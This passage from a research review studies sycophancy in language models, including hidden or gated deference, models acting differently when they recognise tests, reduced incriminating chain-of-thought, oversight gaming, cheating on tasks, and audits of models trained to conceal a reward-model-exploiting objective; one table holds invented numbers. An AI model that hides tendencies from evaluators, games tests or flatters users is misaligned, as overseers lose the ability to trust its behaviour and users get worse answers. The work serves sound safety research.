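where $\text{correct}(y)$ is 1 if the reply gives the right answer and 0 otherwise, and the sum covers the replies that directly follow it. A reply therefore scores well if it leads the debate toward the truth, whether by holding firm or by conceding. Preference training favours high-scoring replies over low-scoring alternatives, with equal numbers of examples of resisting and accepting.

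The researchers compared this with training on only one kind of example. The last two columns of the table come from a balanced test. In half of its dialogues the model starts with the right answer and its partner argues for a wrong one, and in the other half the roles are reversed.

| Llama-3.1-70B | Adopts misinformation, % | Accuracy after "Are you sure?", % | Right after a bad argument, % | Right after a good argument, % |
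|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.8 | 40.1 | 54.5 | 61.5 |
| Trained to resist | 15.1 | 43.5 | 50.7 | 13.7 |
| Trained to accept | 85.8 | 55.7 | 41.7 | 66.2 |
| Trained on both | 22.7 | 73.4 | 80.4 | 68.7 |

The model trained to resist looks best on the misinformation test, where every persuader is wrong. It also barely changed its answers after "Are you sure?", but its accuracy before the question was only 43.9%, compared with 73.1% for the original model. In some training runs it learned to refuse to answer at all. It accepted few corrections, as did the two smaller models trained to resist.

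After Llama-3.1-8B was trained on both kinds, a regression predicted 96% of its choices to keep or change its answer from two numbers: how probable it found its own answer and how probable it found the alternative. How confident the other speaker sounded made no significant difference. The model had apparently learned to keep answers it found likely and give up ones it found unlikely. None of the consistency methods had taught this when they reduced the influence of right and wrong suggestions alike.

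This rule works when the more plausible answer is the true one, as is often the case in trivia. A model that is confident in a wrong answer would still reject a user's correct one, and a model could still accept a false claim that seems plausible. The rule also ignores who is speaking, so a doctor and a stranger who propose the same diagnosis would have the same influence.

### When testimony should win

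In *Resist, Update, Reject*, Yang and Yeung (2026) trained a model to take the speaker's reliability into account. They extended their earlier puzzles, in which the evidence determines how confident a good reasoner should be. Suppose there are two possible answers and the evidence supports one with probability $p$. A speaker who is right with probability $r$, and whose judgement is independent of that evidence, then asserts the other. By the Bayesian weighting described earlier, the model should switch exactly when $r > p$. If the speaker is right 75% of the time, the model should switch if it was 70% confident in its answer, but not if it was 80% confident. In decorrelated data, $r$ is always 0.5, so there is never a case where the model should switch.

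Mixing examples of resisting and updating doesn't by itself teach this rule. Yang and Yeung first trained Qwen2.5-7B to resist bare assertions and accept testimony, with targets that ignored the speaker's reliability. They varied the weight on the updating examples and measured how often the model responded correctly to three kinds of speaker.

| Qwen2.5-7B | Resists bare pressure, % | Updates on a reliable speaker, % | Rejects a speaker no better than chance, % |
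|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 | 67 | 52 |
| Original, with the rule in its prompt | 23 | 75 | 57 |
| Updating examples at weight 0 | 68 | 0 | 85 |
| Updating examples at weight 0.5 | 56 | 54 | 30 |
| Updating examples at weight 2 | 31 | 97 | 0 |
| Targets that depend on reliability | 74 | 100 | 100 |

Changing the weight only made the model defer more or less to all testimony. The original model could partly tell a reliable speaker from an unreliable one, and this training largely destroyed that ability. Yang and Yeung attribute the loss to the training targets, because training doesn't reward a model for attending to reliability if the targets never depend on it.

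For the last row, they wrote examples in which the speaker states a reliability and the correct response follows the rule. Reliabilities and prior confidences vary independently enough that the model can't succeed by memorising which reliabilities to trust. After DPO on these examples, the model made the right choice in 84% of test cases, up from 64%. It also required a more reliable speaker when the evidence for its own answer was stronger, in line with the rule. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 87% over three training runs, though one run reached only 74%.

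The type of training also mattered. A different preference method, IPO, worked equally well, but fine-tuning Qwen on the correct responses alone left it at 50%. Recipes like Wei and colleagues', which also train only on correct responses, may have the same problem, although this result comes from one model and one kind of puzzle.

Yang and Yeung describe the learned threshold as about 0.1 too cautious, but their figures suggest that the error depends on the prior. The model switched at a reliability of about 0.75 when its prior was 0.6, and at about 0.89 when its prior was 0.9. The model handled percentages, which were absent from training, but got only 43% right when the speaker gave a frequency such as "3 of 4 comparable cases".

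More worryingly, the trained model relies on what speakers say about their own reliability. When an independent audit contradicted the speaker's figure, the trained model followed the audit 25% of the time, compared with 46% for the original model. A user could therefore gain influence by claiming to be reliable. Real users seldom state an accuracy rate, and outside a puzzle there is no exact value of $p$ to compare it with. The experiment shows that preference training can teach a model when to follow a user's opinion if the data contain the relevant information, but it remains open whether a model can learn this from ordinary conversations.

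### Giving the model room to reconsider

Some of the apparent conflict between resisting users who are wrong and listening to users who are right may come from cutting the models' reasoning short. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) asked models multiple-choice questions and challenged every answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model then wrote a reply of limited length before giving its final answer. Lee counted how many right answers became wrong and how many wrong answers became right.

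| Model and questions | Maximum reply, tokens | Right answers abandoned, % | Wrong answers corrected, % | Change in accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 8.4 | 12.3 | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 13.6 | 43.2 | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 13.0 | 21.8 | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 12.6 | 43.1 | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC-Challenge | 96 | 3.6 | 21.3 | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC-Challenge | 1,024 | 3.6 | 49.6 | +3.9 |

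With short replies, being challenged made little difference or did slight harm. With long ones it helped, mainly because the models corrected far more of their mistakes. If $a$ is the accuracy before the challenge, $k$ the share of right answers abandoned and $c$ the share of wrong answers corrected, accuracy changes by

$$\Delta = (1-a)c - ak$$

The challenge therefore raises accuracy when $a$ is below $c/(c+k)$. A model that is already very accurate has more right answers to abandon and fewer mistakes to correct. On ARC-Challenge, OLMo-2-7B corrected 37% of its mistakes and abandoned only 13% of its right answers, yet its estimated accuracy fell by 1.2 points because it had started at 77%. That drop is small enough to be due to chance.

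Reply length also changed how closely the two behaviours seemed related. Lee trained a probe to separate wrong answers that a model later corrected from those it kept, then used it to predict which right answers the model would abandon. In all three models, the probe improved on predictions from the model's confidence when replies were short, but added nothing when they were long. A general readiness to change the answer may therefore affect both behaviours when the model has to respond quickly, and matter less when it can work through the problem. Ma and colleagues' steering tests scored fixed answers without letting the models write anything, so they may have made the two behaviours look harder to separate than they are in a full conversation.

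However, Lee's models gave their first answers without reasoning and could reason only when challenged, so many of the corrections may owe more to the extra reasoning than to the user's doubt. A neutral request to work through the question might have produced the same gains with fewer right answers lost. The challenge also contained no evidence, so these results concern a model's ability to find its own mistakes and don't show whether it would accept a good argument from the user. Lee also tested only ordinary assistants, none larger than 8 billion parameters. Repeating the comparison before and after anti-sycophancy training would show whether a model that has learned to resist pushback still uses the extra reasoning to correct itself.

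## What evidence would show a changed disposition

A model that has stopped repeating its users' mistakes may no longer be sycophantic, or may still be so in other contexts. In either case, it may have become harder to correct. Several tests can help tell these outcomes apart, but each can mislead if used alone.

| Test | Removed | Hidden | Wrongly targeted | How the test can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
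| New kinds of cue, and familiar cues in new places | Opinions have little pull anywhere | The pull returns in some contexts | Opinions and good evidence both lose influence | A new cue may work through a mechanism that the training never touched |
| Users who are right as well as wrong | The model accepts well-supported corrections | The same on familiar prompts, but it defers too readily elsewhere | The model rejects corrections it should accept | A bare suggestion reads the same whether it is right or wrong |
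| Shifts in probability | No larger than in a model that never deferred | Clear shifts on unfamiliar prompts, even where the answer holds | Evidence barely shifts the probabilities either | A large shift in log-odds can be a tiny change in probability |
| Changing the internal state | Only a strong intervention produces deference | A weak intervention restores it | Reducing deference also reduces the use of evidence | A strong intervention can create a tendency that was never there |
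| Relearning | As slow as in a model that never deferred | Faster, if a gate did the hiding | Training the model to accept evidence brings back some deference | Remembered examples speed up relearning, and a cancelled tendency can return slowly |
| Realistic conversations | The same behaviour as in tests | More deference when the prompt seems real | Real users' valid corrections fail too | The model may still recognise a test |

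### Measuring the pull of an opinion

Most studies count how often an opinion flips the answer, which misses any pull too weak to do so. A graded measure compares the probability $p_0$ that the model gives the user's option when the prompt contains no opinion with the probability $p_1$ when it does:

$$\text{pull} = \ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

Suppose a wrong option's probability rises from 1% to 7% when the user endorses it. The model's answer doesn't change, but the wrong option's log-odds rise by about 2. On a harder question, where the wrong option starts at 30%, the same increase would raise it to 76%. This model would therefore get a perfect score on a test that used only easy questions and counted changed answers.

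These probabilities can be misleading, since Gupta and colleagues found that the answer implied by a model's first output token differed from its written answer on up to a fifth of prompts. Sampling many complete answers and counting them is safer, but measuring options that the model rarely picks takes many more samples.

After rate-matching training (RMCT), Gemma favoured one answer letter. To correct for this, Gupta and colleagues also used a stricter count, in which they treated every wrong answer as following the cue and left out questions whose correct answer was the favoured letter. For cues just after the options, RMCT reduced wrong-cue following by 18% on this count, compared with 54% on the original count.

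The test cues should come from people or programs that did not help write the training cues. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar precaution for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Half of the prompts in each fixed test came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. Sycophancy tests should also vary the position of the cue, since consistency training often failed when a familiar cue came after the answer options.

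Before testing some of their methods, Gupta and colleagues set a criterion that accounts for users who are right. They would call a method selective if it reduced how often the model followed wrong suggestions by at least five percentage points, and reduced how often it followed correct ones by no more than half as much. A similar score should also guide the choice of training settings. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the score they used to choose learning rates never rewarded following a correct suggestion, so it could favour models that resist suggestions even when the user is right.

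The test should also include users who offer evidence or have a known record of being right, because a bare suggestion gives no sign of whether it is correct. Yang and Yeung's model learned to take a speaker's stated reliability into account, so this standard is realistic.

### Testing the mechanism

Intervening on the model's internal state can reveal that the user's opinion still influences the model even when its answers don't show it. For example, researchers could copy the outputs of the attention heads that carry the user's opinion from a prompt where the model defers into one where it doesn't. If the answer changes, the later layers still respond to that signal. Gupta and colleagues did the reverse after consistency training. They reset such heads to their values without the cue, which corrected most of the remaining errors.

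A failed intervention is harder to interpret, because researchers may have picked the wrong direction or layer. Bajwa and Poesio compared two ways of finding a direction in Llama-3.1-8B. One takes the average difference between examples with and without a behaviour, and the other trains a logistic regression classifier to separate them. For deception, the classifier's direction was better for detection and the average difference was better for steering. For sycophancy, the reverse was true. The best layer for steering could also come well before the best layer for detection, so researchers can't rely on a successful probe to choose where to intervene.

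Bajwa and Poesio scale each direction so that a strength of 1 moves the average activation without the behaviour onto the average activation with it, which helps in comparing interventions of different strengths. If, on a scale taken from the same sycophantic model, a trained model began deferring at a strength of 0.3 and a model that never deferred needed 1.5, that would suggest that the trained model had kept part of the mechanism.

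Small technical choices can change the results of tests like these. When Gupta and colleagues merged the small additions that LoRA learns into the original weights, stored at lower precision, the results for 48 of 51 trained models changed by more than a tolerance they set in advance. Researchers should therefore run the behavioural tests, the interventions and the relearning on exactly the same form of each model.

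Relearning tests should use new questions and wording, because the repaired Qwen3-8B may have relapsed quickly only by remembering replies from its earlier training.

### A proposed experiment

The experiment below is a proposal, and all of its numbers are invented. It would compare a treated model with three others. All four would be made from the same starting assistant, which should defer to users as little as possible.

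| Model | Earlier training | Final training | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | Learns to defer to users | Decorrelated opinions | Shows the effect of the remedy |
| Never sycophantic | Sees the same prompts, but learns answers that don't depend on the opinion | Decorrelated opinions | Shows how the remedy affects a model without the tendency |
| Sham-treated | Learns to defer to users | The same questions and answers, with no opinions in the prompts | Shows what further training does by itself |
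| Gated | Learns to defer to users | Decorrelated opinions in one format, with continued deference in others | Shows whether the tests can detect hiding |

The gated model could learn to ignore an opinion that comes before the question and defer to one that comes after it. Its builders would know that it is still sycophantic when the opinion comes second. If a test doesn't distinguish this model from the never-sycophantic one, a good score on that test is very little evidence that the treated model's disposition has changed.

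The people running the tests should not know which model is which, and they should write down in advance how they will interpret each result. They would also need several training runs of every model, because runs can differ a lot. They could choose the directions and layers for interventions using a separate copy of the gated model, then apply the same choices to all four models. Otherwise, they might keep searching the treated model until some intervention happened to work.

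The table lists three patterns the treated model might show. The corrections in the third row come with good evidence, and the last row gives the number of new examples a model needs before the pull of an opinion reaches 1.

| Invented results | Never sycophantic | Sham-treated | Gated | Treated: removed | Treated: partly hidden | Treated: removed but stubborn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull of a familiar cue | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
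| Pull of new cues in new positions | 0.2 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Corrections accepted | 70% | 71% | 69% | 70% | 68% | 25% |
| Examples needed to relearn | 200 | 0 | 10 | 180 | 30 | 190 |

The familiar cue can't distinguish any of the three patterns. On new cues, we can place the treated model on a scale from the never-sycophantic model to the gated one:

$$h = \frac{\text{treated} - \text{never sycophantic}}{\text{gated} - \text{never sycophantic}}$$

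A score near 0 means the treated model behaves like one that never had the tendency, and a score near 1 means it behaves like one known to be hiding it. In the removal pattern, $h = (0.3 - 0.2)/(1.7 - 0.2)$, or about 0.07. In the partly hidden pattern, it is 0.67. Applying the formula to the logarithm of the number of relearning examples gives 0.04 and 0.63, respectively. Agreement between two tests this different would be much stronger evidence than either alone.

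The stubborn model scores close to 0 on both tests, so its sycophancy seems to be gone. But it accepts only 25% of well-supported corrections, compared with 70% for the never-sycophantic model. This would support the view that the training had the wrong target, and the other rows could not have shown this.

The sham-treated model helps separate the effect of the treatment from that of further training. If its pull on familiar cues had fallen from 2 to 0.5, further training on the questions, with or without opinions, would probably explain most of the treated model's improvement. Gupta and colleagues saw a similar effect in Gemma, where training on the model's own answers without cues produced two-thirds of the reduction that BCT did.

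Some results would count against the test itself. If the gated model needed 190 examples to relearn sycophancy and the never-sycophantic model needed 200 to learn it, relearning speed could not detect that kind of hiding, and researchers should ignore the treated model's score on this test.

Researchers also can't use a gated model to check whether the tests detect cancellation, where a new component offsets the opinion's influence everywhere. To check this, they could freeze the sycophantic model, which leaves the opinion's original route of influence intact, and train only a small addition to its last few layers, using decorrelated opinions in many formats. They could then test whether someone who doesn't know where the addition is can find a small intervention that restores the sycophancy. Deleting the addition would be uninformative, because undoing any other training would also bring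 the sycophancy back.

The hardest model to build for this experiment is one that was never sycophantic, because base models follow cues in plain text before any assistant training and so may have some tendency to defer. If the comparison model has that tendency, the experiment could show that a treated model had returned to the same starting level, but not that it had lost the tendency entirely. Researchers should also repeat the experiment on sycophancy that arose in ordinary preference training, because sycophancy they induced with a few thousand examples may be easier to remove.

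### When the model recognises a test

All of these tests could fail if a model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. In the two-number model, this is a gate that closes for tests in general, whatever cue they contain. A prompt in which an invented professor endorses a false sum hardly resembles an ordinary conversation, so a capable model could easily recognise it as a test. The small models in most sycophancy experiments are less likely to recognise tests than the assistants people use.

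Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. A model may mention the test in its written reasoning, or its awareness may show only in its activations. *where we are on evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post, describes Apollo Research's tests of Meta's Muse Spark, in which the model named Apollo in its reasoning and called some scenarios "classic alignment honeypots".

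Anthropic measures both kinds. For Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit of the model's behaviour, and a judge then scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the evidence links the model's suspicion that it is being tested to a specific choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts reached that level. The figures for earlier models were 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The Mythos 5.2 result also applies to Claude Fable 5.2, since *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes them as the same underlying model with different safeguards.

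The 43% may understate how often the model noticed a test, because transcripts where it noticed but did nothing about it score 5 or less. Cheema mainly criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the awareness changes the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, we can't tell how much to adjust the other results.

One way to estimate the effect is to tell the model that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) added the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour" to a task that tempts models to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts without the line and 7% with it. For Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. Peralice calls the work very tentative, and because such measurements are expensive, it tested only one added line on one task. It also measured cheating,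 and telling a model about a test may affect sycophancy differently.

The same comparison would be easy to run on sycophancy. Researchers would ask the model each question with and without the user's opinion, and with and without telling the model it is being tested. They would then check whether the opinion affects the model's answers less when it is told about the test.

However, this comparison would underestimate the effect if the model already suspected a test in some of the unmarked prompts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model defers to 5% of mistaken users when it thinks it is in a test and 30% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 40% of the unmarked prompts, the measured rate is

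$$0.4 \times 5\% + 0.6 \times 30\% = 20\%$$

The sycophancy rate is 30% in ordinary use, 20% in the unmarked test and 5% when the test is announced. Comparing the two tests therefore gives an awareness effect of 15 points, although the full effect is 25. The unmarked test also underestimates the rate in ordinary use by 10 points.

Researchers can try to suppress a model's suspicion that it is being tested and see whether sycophancy rises. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on inhibiting the model's internal representations of evaluation awareness. According to a summary of that card in *Evaluation Awareness*, the model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. A sycophancy experiment using this method would need a control, because disturbing a model's activations can change its answers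 for unrelated reasons.

### What developers report

Developers now publish more about evaluation awareness than about whether a model's sycophancy is hidden. Anthropic's June 2026 summary of its Claude Sonnet 5 tests describes the model as markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but reports a slight increase in "wet blanket" responses, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. Tracking both is a good idea because a model could easily replace flattery with needless criticism, but neither measure shows whether the model accepts a valid correction. Anthropic also reports that the model mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, so we can't tell from these results how much of the improvement would carry over to ordinary conversations.

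OpenAI's September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra has sections on hallucinations, deceptive interactions with users, alignment and monitorability. According to OpenAI's contents list, none of the headings in those sections mentions sycophancy, though some of the tests may still be relevant to it.

In the card, OpenAI uses "metagaming" for reasoning about how a response will be graded, rewarded or monitored, and "oversight gaming" for acting on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the test result is supposed to mean. Correcting a user only because a grader might be watching would be oversight gaming. But OpenAI measures what the model writes in its chain of thought, and it also reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling that text and less likely to include incriminating information in it. A low rate of written metagaming would therefore be weak evidence that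 the model had not recognised a test. OpenAI cautions that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

The trend continued with GPT-6.2 Astra in November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites OpenAI's overview, which says the new model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and showed more signs of evaluation awareness. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores may even mean the new model is less aligned, because tests become more misleading as models get better at recognising them.

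Building a test from real work can make it harder to recognise. OpenAI ran a simulation on more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. In that simulation, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. A sycophancy test could use real conversations, with permission. Researchers would change only the user's stated opinion and compare the replies, without adding an invented professor or an obviously false sum.

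### Audits of models with planted tendencies

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors can find a tendency that was deliberately planted and hidden. They trained a model to exploit the known biases of reward models and to avoid admitting it. This is sycophancy toward the system that scores responses, and it can make the model's answers to users worse. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three found it, using interpretability tools, conversations with the model and searches of its training data. The fourth team, which failed, could converse with the model but had no access to its weights or training data.

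*AuditBench* (2026) extended this approach to a collection of models with different hidden behaviours, including deference to users. Automated auditors found some of these behaviours, but success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted and concealed them. Tools that worked well on their own didn't always help an auditor that had to choose when to use them.

These audits show that detection is possible, but the auditors knew or had good reason to suspect there was something to find. Auditors of a treated model also need to measure false alarms. In the proposed experiment, they would examine the gated and never-sycophantic models under the same conditions. If they reported hidden sycophancy equally often in both, the same report about the treated model would not be evidence of hidden sycophancy.

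Interpretability tools can help find a surviving mechanism, but they can't yet confirm that none exists. If a probe or similar tool detected an intention to please the user just before the model changed its answer, researchers could test that lead by intervening on the activations. If it detected nothing, a mechanism could still exist in a part of the computation that the tool doesn't cover.
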